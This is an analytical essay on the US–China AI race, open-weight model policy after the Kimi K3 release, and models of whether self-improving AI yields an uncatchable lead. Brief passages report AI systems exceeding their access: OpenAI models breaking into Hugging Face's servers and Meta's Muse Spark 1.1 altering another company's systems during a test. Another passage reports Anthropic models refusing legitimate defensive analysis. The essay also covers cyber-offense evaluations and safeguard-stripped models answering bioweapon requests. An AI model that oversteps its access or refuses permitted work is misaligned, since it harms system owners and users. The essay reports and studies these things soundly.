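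The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, though Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were running "several different AI races", one of which is to make models more efficient.

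Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and now runs national security policy at Anthropic, sees China's intentions very differently. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies, above all AI. He cited an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "firmly seize the initiative" in AI. Xi also acknowledged in that speech that China lacked basic theory and key technologies.

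The two readings are partly compatible. Xi's words show that China wants to lead in AI, but he does not mention AGI or a plan to dominate other countries with it. A government could pursue leadership in factories, robots and exports and still regard superintelligence as speculation.

Public documents are also a poor guide to secret programs. Better evidence against a Chinese state project to build AGI is that the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which such a project would probably require and which would be hard to hide. But this may reflect China's limited means more than its wishes. Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI points out that, with few advanced chips, Chinese developers would be unwise to bet everything on enormous training runs. If they obtained the chips, the government might reconsider. Rendall and colleagues say only that China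 does not "yet" appear determined to race to superintelligence.

If they are right, it is harder to argue that a modest American rule would let China win. But someone who believes in an uncatchable lead could conclude that the United States should hurry while China is focused on other things. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to recognize the importance of AGI eventually. American urgency might make that happen sooner, which is why Arbel and Tokson say belief in the race could be self-fulfilling.

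### Why the argument may still be right

People who invoke China can answer that its progress is real, whatever they gain by mentioning it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites tracking data in which Chinese models could handle about 75% of engineering tasks at around a fifth of the cost of American models, though the American models kept an advantage on the hardest tasks. Chhabra told senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, calls China an "all-purpose bogeyman" but also reports Chan's warning that Beijing's ambitions cannot be dismissed. China could also become a dangerous competitor without aiming at AGI, since it could follow American companies there.

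Many officials probably believe what they say. Axios reporters found that Biden's senior staff were unusually blunt in private, where every conversation came back to keeping China from winning. The staff would have had less reason to talk this way in private if China were only a public excuse. Anthropic also gave up customers when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, although it could gain from weaker Chinese competitors. The Transformer article grants that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

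A claim that serves its speaker's interests can still be true. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that want those chips, asks for tighter ones. Both would gain from the policy they favor, and at least one of them must be wrong about what the controls do. Their interests are a reason to check their claims carefully, but don't show which claims are correct.

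Another argument is that common rules would bind the two countries unequally. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects regulations of the sort that China proposes to hurt the United States more. It argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement, whereas its trading partners enforce treaties as law. This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but it has less force against domestic rules, which do not depend on China keeping its promises.

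Opponents of domestic rules often assume that China will not regulate its own companies. A Lawfare article treats this as a fallacy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list some of the contrary evidence. China has been working on a national AI law since 2023, its leaders proposed an AI security oversight system in 2024, and its developers already have to censor political topics. Censorship is only loosely comparable to American safety rules, since it takes companies effort without making their models safer in the sense that matters here, but Chinese developers are clearly regulated.

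Even if this reply is entirely correct, we can't tell from it which rules the United States can adopt without risking its lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be to slow down comfortably, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. When measurements showed Chinese models months behind, people turned to other supposed Chinese advantages, such as talent, electricity or data.

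Qian thinks these advantages matter little over the length of a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's abundant electricity cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips, which Chhabra also considers China's greatest weakness. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so companies in both countries train on much the same internet.

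Qian attributes the argument's persistence to anxiety about losing, which benchmarks do little to calm. If a country will regulate only once its lead is large enough, but never decides how large that is, it has in practice decided not to regulate. Anyone who believes a lead can become uncatchable ought to be able to describe one, because the United States could then stop hurrying when it had such a lead.

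### How it looks from China

Chinese commentators have objected to both sides of the American debate. In a September 2026 article in the state-run *Global Times*, republished by Sputnik, the experts interviewed said that both those who wanted to slow AI down and those who refused a moratorium wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that officials wanted to preserve American technological dominance and that companies talked of slowing down to stop competitors from narrowing the gap. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

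The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei had combined his call for a slower pace with demands for tighter chip controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models. He presented the larger lead as a way to make room for caution, but these proposals could easily look to Beijing like a request that China stay behind while American companies take their time. The article is a poor sample of Chinese opinion, though, because a state newspaper chose whom to quote. It is better evidence of what the government is willing to let people hear than of what its leaders privately believe.

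The foreign ministry was more restrained. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in response to the slowdown debate that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. American talk of a race also affects arguments inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening words about a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules of their own.

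## How the claim is used in the dispute over open-weight models

Both sides of the dispute over open-weight models appeal to the idea of an uncatchable lead. Some people want developers to publish their models so that nobody can get such a lead. Others want to restrict publication so that the United States does not give up its lead. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when a Chinese company released a model nearly as good as the best American ones.

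### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it was clearly the strongest open model ever released. On one widely used index, only models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher. The day after the unveiling, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In the same speech, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

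Within days the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, to prevent a crippling cyberattack and to keep the American lead (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Officials also alleged theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Lambert thought copying could explain only a small part of K3's ability.

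The industry answered with a letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signers argue that the country's leadership depends less on any one frontier model than on an open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector. They say open models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training their own, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. The signers ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions, and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal measures.

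The signers also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signers think prohibition is the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of comparable ability.

By August 2 the letter had 235 signers, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They included Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, as well as Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models and had not signed at first. David Sacks accused Anthropic, which did not sign, of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signers have interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and companies that build products on other people's models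 want cheap ones. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) finds self-interest on every side, including among academics like Artzi himself, whose research relies on open models.

### Openness as a defense against domination

The signers warn that relying on a few closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". This is a mild form of the argument that openness prevents an uncatchable lead. A company far ahead of everyone else could decide who may use its AI, at what price and for what purposes. If a developer slightly behind publishes its weights, rivals, universities and small countries get a model close to the frontier without paying to train it, and the leader has much less to withhold.

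James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), points out that governments as well as companies can use this power. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he cites the Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, which gave the people relying on them no say. People who have downloaded a model do not face that risk.

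But the defense works only if the recipients have enough chips to run what they download. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Many governments and large companies could afford that, but most universities would have to rent it.

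Having a model's weights also doesn't give anyone the means to make the next model. Landay calls most current releases "open distribution" because the developers withhold the training data and often the code. A university that has K3 can use and adapt it but can't see how Moonshot made it, so the university stays near the frontier only as long as someone keeps publishing new weights.

The argument's most serious weakness is that developers choose what to publish. A company that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead would have a strong reason not to release it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already keeps its Doubao models closed, and Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted full release and managers who wanted revenue. A leader that kept its models closed could still download the ones others released. Kokotajlo's imagined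 front-runner gained its advantage this way, by keeping its own discoveries secret while using those of others.

### Openness as giving the lead away

The clearest example for the opposite argument is Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta trained the largest version on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American companies could not legally sell to China. Anyone in China could then download the trained model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* presents this as a contradiction in American policy, since the export controls were supposed to withhold the capabilities that the release provided.

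How much such a release reduces the leader's advantage depends on how soon rivals could have built something as good. If they were four months away, they get a one-time gain of four months, though they may also use the model to speed up their own research. Four months would matter enormously to someone who expects a short period to decide the outcome, but very little to someone who expects leads to shrink over time. The argument therefore justifies a ban only if a lead could become uncatchable, or nearly so.

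By 2026 the leading American companies kept their best models closed, and the strongest open models were Chinese. Stopping American businesses from using K3 would not take it away from anyone else. Just Security argues that closing the remaining American open models would not slow China, and would push governments, universities and startups that cannot afford closed systems toward Chinese models.

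Amodei came to a similar view of bans from a much more alarming premise. In his reply to the letter, on Anthropic's website, he wrote that his main fear was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than America's and using it for "permanent military superiority", which is the strongest form of the uncatchable lead. But he thought this danger was the same whether or not Chinese companies published their weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against copying, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

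His reasoning applies to weights that a rival publishes. It would not justify publishing an American system that can do AI research on its own. Aschenbrenner expected a thief to use such a system to start a second intelligence explosion. The letter's signers do not discuss this kind of system.

If publishing a model could give away a decisive lead, it is odd that Beijing allows it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, attributed this mostly to "strategic blindness" about where AI is heading. He also mentioned China's shortage of chips for serving customers and its habit of exporting aggressively. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* supports the point about chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, so it gave up less than one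 might think by letting others host the model.

A simpler explanation is that a follower risks little by releasing its models openly. An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) that only the United States had enough computing power to use such models in a way that threatened China, and it already had better ones. This reason would no longer hold if China took the lead. Chinese officials have already met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Webster thinks Beijing could stop open releases whenever it wanted and so far has chosen not to.

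### Adoption as the lead that matters

The letter's signers say America will win "by diffusing" AI into factories, hospitals and farms. On this view, a country with the best models could still lose if everyone else built on its rival's models.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) warns that the United States could keep a narrow lead in capability but lose the power to set technical standards. Luong describes how this might happen. Chinese companies publish their models and charge little for access, and developers around the world adapt them. The adaptations and feedback improve the next generation, which attracts more developers. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026, Moonshot's K2.5 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one index of ability at a quarter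 of the price, $1.20 against $4.81 per million tokens (words or parts of words).

Some Chinese scholars hope for the same result. The law professor Zhang Huibin, quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that receive Chinese models as a public good to "naturally accept" the accompanying standards and rules. In Washington, the worry is that American companies will depend on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. In November 2026 the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

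All of this assumes that users would find it hard to leave, but open-weight models are unusually easy to leave. In a 2025 essay from Stanford's Hazy Research group on whether the world's AI should run on "American or Chinese rails", the author grants in a footnote that Chinese open models running on American services benefit everyone, and that such models quickly become commodities. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company's investigators used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Nvidia had compressed. The Chinese developer was not involved and could not have cut off the service.

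Users of an open model rely on its maker for the next version. If Chinese releases stopped, they would keep the models they had but fall behind until they switched to others. But recent download trends suggest that switching does not take long. American open models led in downloads until 2025, when Chinese ones first overtook them. That should not have happened so easily if an early lead in adoption were hard to overcome.

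The adoption argument is stronger for things that nobody can download. Stout thinks the greater long-term risk is that companies everywhere will use Chinese chips and the software written for them. Published weights encourage this, because Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to run a popular model well. Luong adds that cheap models let Chinese manufacturers put AI into factories and robots, which produce specialized data that competitors cannot easily get. Luong suggests that this kind of lead might last as long as the Western one in semiconductors, but does not measure it.

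### Free models and the money for research

Ball's objection to open models was economic. In a July 17 post, reposted by onusoz (2026), he called them "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on chips and data centers. Lambert agrees, arguing that good free models force the closed companies to cut their prices, which leaves less profit to put into the next model. Investors also expect those companies to be worth less in the long run and so become less willing to fund them.

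On this argument, open models slow everyone, because followers who learn from the leader have less to learn from. Someone who wants America to reach superintelligence first could still see them as an attack on America, which has more to lose. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists undermining American companies' revenue as one of five reasons for China's releases. Lambert considers the slowdown a net good because it allows more time to solve hard problems and keeps any one company from controlling the technology. Ball fears that it ends with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, which he calls "full AI communism".

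The growth figures of Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If spending on hardware stopped growing, while chips got cheaper and algorithms improved at their previous rates, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. A year's progress at the old rate would then take about 19 months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, with less money for experiments. This would be a substantial delay but far from a halt, and the estimate assumes a much worse collapse in funding than anyone has observed.

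Stout replies that free substitutes are no threat if customers still want to pay for the most capable models. If they don't, he argues, the extra ability isn't worth the price to them. He compares open models to Linux, the free operating system on which companies built Android and much of cloud computing. In *Open-source communism*, the blogger continuouswritting compares weights to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft give away while earning money from everything around them.

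Artzi identifies the weak point in these comparisons, which is that people build open-source software mostly by contributing their labor, while training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and electricity that someone has to pay for. If open developers have been learning from closed models, they have been relying on the closed companies' spending, and cheaper imitation cannot replace that spending.

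Some companies have reasons to pay for open models. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and in August 2026 it agreed to spend $6 billion licensing technology from the startup Poolside to build an open rival to K3 and DeepSeek (Tao, 2026, *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure*). Such spending would make up for part of any lost revenue. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* links K3 to a 1.4% fall in the Nasdaq index on one Friday. Technology stocks were already falling, so this is weak evidence that K3 frightened investors, and a single day's prices cannot show whether companies will build fewer data centers.

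Ball said he might be comfortable with open models as capable as K3, and did not ask for a ban. He predicted that the administration would instead have its agencies issue vague warnings about Chinese models until banks and other regulated businesses stopped using them. Stout calls this protectionism without the burden of proving harm. The disclosure rule under discussion in November would also discourage use without forbidding it.

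### What open release does to oversight

The letter's signers argue that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, because many outsiders can examine a model, find its faults and develop safeguards. The investigation at Hugging Face gives them a good example. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the company first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one, whereas the open model did what the investigators needed.

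Amodei doubts that openness generally helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology, where he worries that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He wants to settle such questions by testing each model.

British and American government testers tried this with K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of a target, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop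 it from trying any of this.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public gets the versions with safeguards, so the gap in raw ability understates K3's usefulness to an ordinary criminal. A weaker model that attempts any request may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses, and the test did not compare K3 with the American models as the public gets them.

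Users can also remove whatever safeguards an open model has. Thousands of stripped versions already circulate, according to CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked one such Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. No one can recall an open model after its release. The order that Landay treats as a warning about closed AI quickly took two models off the market, but no government could do the same to K3.

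*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the voluntary government review of new models that grew out of the American executive order in June covers only closed models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might later review open models whose abilities had increased sharply. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects that the decision to publish a model's weights has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test version 1.2 less strictly than version 1.1.

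Critics answer that a ban on models that failed such a review would be pointless, since people abroad would download them anyway. MacCarthy replies that most people get models through Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. Stout thinks a ban on the files themselves would be on weak legal ground, partly because the main emergency law exempts informational materials, but he too expects rules for services to survive in court. K3's size makes controlling services more practical, since few people could run the model without a large hosting company. That advantage may not last, because DeepSeek has transferred the reasoning of its R1 model into versions with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

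### Agreements when the weights are already public

*The Manhattan Trap* relied on inspectors finding the largest groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training and track AI chips to check compliance. Chip tracking cannot prevent someone with few chips from downloading an open-weight model just below the limit and improving it, which takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. A secret project that began this way would also have a better chance of finishing between inspections. A limit on training would therefore need a matching limit on what developers may publish.

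Open models are easier to check than closed ones. Each government can download the other's models and test them without sending inspectors or asking for secrets. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) suggests starting with a working group of experts on high-risk open models, which could later develop shared standards and discuss limits for closed models. MacCarthy thinks Washington would have more influence in such talks if it required any model sold in the United States to pass its safety review.

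Some in China support restricting the release of frontier open models. At a May 2026 meeting convened by a court of the Supreme People's Court, the scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers register ordinary open models, submit frontier ones to a security assessment, and in principle not publish those that bear on national security. Chinese experts are much less willing to accept a general pause. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* quotes Gao Wen, an adviser on China's national AI strategy, as saying that development comes first. He would limit only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. An agreement on which models nobody should publish therefore looks easier to reach than one to slow development.

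### If an uncatchable lead is possible, and if it is not

If a fast takeoff could produce an uncatchable lead, publishing ordinary models would do little to prevent it. In the earlier worked example, a follower only 7 months behind was briefly outmatched 28 to 1, and open models may well be that far behind. Publishing an AI able to automate AI research would be much more effective, because anyone with enough chips could then start their own intelligence explosion, making it hard for any single company or government to dominate. But no one could pause either, since the six months of caution that Aschenbrenner wanted in the middle of the explosion would require every other owner to stop too. People who mainly fear a dictatorship might accept that trade-off, but those who mainly fear losing control of AI should not, and would have to restrain the owner of a closed system by other means, such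 as outside inspectors or a binding agreement to share the benefits.

If leads always erode, publishing a model gives up only a few months of advantage that the leader would have lost anyway, and most of the strategic case for secrecy disappears. Much of the case for openness as protection against domination disappears too, because rivals would catch up without help. Lower prices and independent research would still favor openness, and the danger of misuse would still count against it, since a criminal can do harm with a dangerous model without being ahead of anyone. The obvious compromise is then a delay before publication. Lambert wants closed models to stay several months ahead of similar open ones so that people can find and fix weaknesses first. A developer who waited two months to test a model might lose some users, but the rapid turnover in downloads suggests that it could win them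 back.

A government that does not know which of these worlds it is in might prefer to withhold the most dangerous models, because it can publish them later but cannot recall them once they are published. *Beyond the Binary* recommends a version of this, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. This reasoning is sound for a model that could help someone make a virus, but weaker for one that could automate research, because if an uncatchable lead is possible, keeping that model secret could also have irreversible effects.

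## Whether AI that improves AI would widen the gap

In the doubling example, the leader became 28 times as capable as the follower, even though both followed the same path and the follower was never more than 7 months behind. People who expect an uncatchable lead often make a stronger claim, that owning the best AI would make the leader improve faster than the follower could. Sytsma built his model for RAND to find out when a lead would keep growing in this way instead of fading.

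### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which make the same good with capital, human workers and AI. Sytsma tracks three gaps between them over 20 years. The technology gap, x, is the difference in how much a unit of labor, human or AI, can produce. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how much AI labor each economy puts to work. The hardware gap, h, is the difference in the chips, data centers and power available to run AI.

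Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader is ahead by a factor of two, and 4.6 means a factor of 100. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so an advantage of 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 after one doubling, 16 to 1 after two, and 256 to 1 after three.

Three equations give the speed at which each gap changes per year:

- Technology: dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)
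- Deployment: dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(the amount by which z exceeds h, if it does)
- Hardware: dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. β is the strength of learning by doing, meaning how much a leader learns about improving AI by using it widely. ρ is the extent to which better AI leads to wider use, and τ reduces deployment when the leader lacks the hardware for it. In the last equation, y is the income gap, and μ is the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware.

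Each of the three λ terms is the rate at which one gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years as the follower copies and catches up. If λx is 0.5, the gap doubles about every 17 months because better technology helps the leader pull further ahead. Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, so leads in deployment and hardware fade unless something else sustains them. Only λx can be positive, which is how he represents recursive self-improvement, and the outcome depends largely on its sign.

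A lead can still grow when λx is negative, if the gaps reinforce each other strongly enough. With plenty of hardware, this happens when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, meaning that learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than imitation and market saturation narrow the gaps. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. The condition is easy to meet in his model. With middling values from the ranges he sampled (0.5 for β and ρ, −0.15 for λx and −0.225 for λz), β × ρ is 0.25 and λx × λz is 0.034.

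But a leader that deploys more and more AI eventually runs short of chips. After that, the lead keeps growing only if the leader turns its income into hardware fast enough. If investment responds quickly to income, this requires β × μ to be greater than λx × (λh + μ). With mid-range values, the left side is 0.026 and the right side is 0.028, so the lead slowly shrinks. The feedback loop therefore starts easily but often stops widening the lead.

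### Where the rate of self-improvement comes from

Sytsma lets λx vary from −0.30 to 0.50. He based the lower end on studies of how quickly knowledge from research goes out of date, a rate economists usually put at about 15% a year. The upper end has no historical precedent, so he derived it from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 estimates of how much faster AI software might improve if AI did the research. Eth and Davidson asked whether better algorithms and training methods could set off an intelligence explosion without any more chips.

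Eth and Davidson put recent software progress at the equivalent of doubling effective compute every six months. That is a fourfold gain each year, or 1.4 as a logarithm. In their scenarios, automating the research makes software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma took a factor of four and calculated:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = about 0.53 a year

A fourfold speed-up adds three times the present rate, or 4.2 a year. He assumes that half of this, 2.1, improves technology in the sense the model uses, and that the leader keeps a quarter of that after rivals have copied the rest. He rounds the result down to 0.5. Earlier work attributing 40 to 60% of the improvement in frontier AI to algorithms gives some support for the half. He gives no evidence for the quarter, and the result is proportional to it. If the leader kept a tenth, the result would be 0.21, and if it kept half, 1.05.

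The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research, so it cannot show whether self-improvement widens the gap. If the follower automates a year later and speeds up by the same factor, the technology gap will have grown by 0.53, which multiplies the leader's advantage by about 1.7, and the extra growth in the gap then stops.

There is also a problem with how Sytsma uses the number. He derived a fixed amount by which the gap grows each year, whatever its size, but in the model λx multiplies the gap, so a bigger gap grows faster. A leader whose technology is already 65% better has a gap of 0.5. If that gap grew by 0.53 a year, the leader's technology would be about 330 times as good as the follower's after ten years. With λx at 0.5 and no other effects, the ratio would have 33 digits.

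Sytsma rightly does not take that last figure literally. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but stay finite. The mistake matters less for whether a 100-fold income gap is possible, since steady growth of 0.53 a year would also produce one within a decade if the follower stayed unautomated throughout.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responds quickly or slowly to differences in productivity, with 500 runs for each combination.

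| Head start | Lead fades (fast investment) | Lead fades (slow investment) | 100-fold income gap within 20 years (fast) | 100-fold income gap within 20 years (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the lead eventually disappears. In about half, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining 28% also count as diverging, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer.

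In this model, making the head start eight times longer barely changes how often the lead fades. It mostly changes how soon an extreme gap appears. A few months more or less at the start therefore matter much less than whether the lead compounds.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λx. They took about ten years on average, though Sytsma says some took only three. In 80 of the other runs, the leader reached the gap by turning income into hardware, and in the remaining two by the development flywheel alone. The routes without self-improving AI were slower, with a median of about 14.5 years.

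Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of his two policies, full-stack denial, tightly controls the leader's advanced chips and slows its building of data centers and other hardware. In its strongest form, the policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 92.8% of the runs without self-improvement, but in only 11.5% of the runs with self-improvement. When it failed in the runs with self-improvement, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. A strong policy that started earlier, while the gap was still small, worked in about a quarter of the runs with self-improvement.

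The contrast results partly from how much he allowed the policy to do. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, the policy cuts it to 0.24, and the lead still reinforces itself. The policy turns λx negative only if it starts below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the positive range. A follower stealing the leader's automated researcher, or a treaty stopping the automation, might lower λx far more, but he did not test either. The 92.8% also comes from only about 80 runs.

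### How much the ranges decide

The shares in the table depend partly on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which by itself made it positive in about 62.5% of the runs. He chose such wide ranges to explore possibilities, and he warns against reading the results as forecasts.

But we can separate the effect of the assumed ranges from the effect of the model. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Without self-improvement, 82 of about 1,500 runs (5%) did. If the other ranges are right, someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI progress would feed on itself should expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time, and someone who puts that chance at nine in ten should expect it about 70% of the time.

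Some of the other ranges are guesses as well. Sytsma writes that there is no empirical precedent for how strong learning by doing is or how strongly quality drives deployment, so he let both vary from no effect to dominant. The model's numbers also stay constant for 20 years, although companies and governments would presumably change course long before their income fell to a hundredth of a rival's.

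He assumes that AI can replace human labor completely. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that an extreme gap can still arise, but that it depends more on how much AI each side is already using. He also assumes that the AI does what its operators want. In the model, the two economies have no allies and can trade only capital with each other. The model doesn't address whether a country 100 times as rich could defeat the other.

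### Whether AI research could run away

The model takes the strength of self-improvement as an input. To estimate that strength, researchers have used a growth equation that economists apply to ideas in general. In this equation, the rate of discovery rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers, because they duplicate one another's work. It also tends to slow as people use up the easy ideas.

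When AI does the research, the number of researchers is roughly the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the AI runs on them. Every gain in efficiency adds researchers, even without more chips. As in Bostrom's formula, progress depends on whether this growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the balance in a number called r. If r is below 1, the difficulty has the greater effect and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper with 20 others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

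They cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimated from past progress in three subfields of AI that r lies between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. These estimates rest on little data, and nobody has yet seen what happens to r when AI does all the work. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains from automation are still too small to cause an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

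The most serious objection is that chips would limit how much AI could speed up research. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need computing power, and an AI researcher cannot get more of it by thinking faster. Suppose a project takes ten days, six for thinking and coding and four for experiments on a fixed set of chips. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take four days, so research could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

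Experiments might also have to grow along with frontier models, if testing a method on a small model tells researchers little about how it works on a large one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, in that case, the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. But they reply that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to large models, and that AI might find better ways to do it. In the example, this would shorten the four days. They say that nobody has the data to settle the question, and most of the data that would settle it is inside the companies.

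Between companies with similar numbers of chips, a chip shortage would probably help the follower by slowing the leader's intelligence explosion. Between countries, a shortage could instead help the leader. If experiments limit progress, the side with more chips keeps improving faster even when the other side has an equally good AI researcher. American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to an estimate in *Foreign Affairs*, and data centers can't be copied the way software can.

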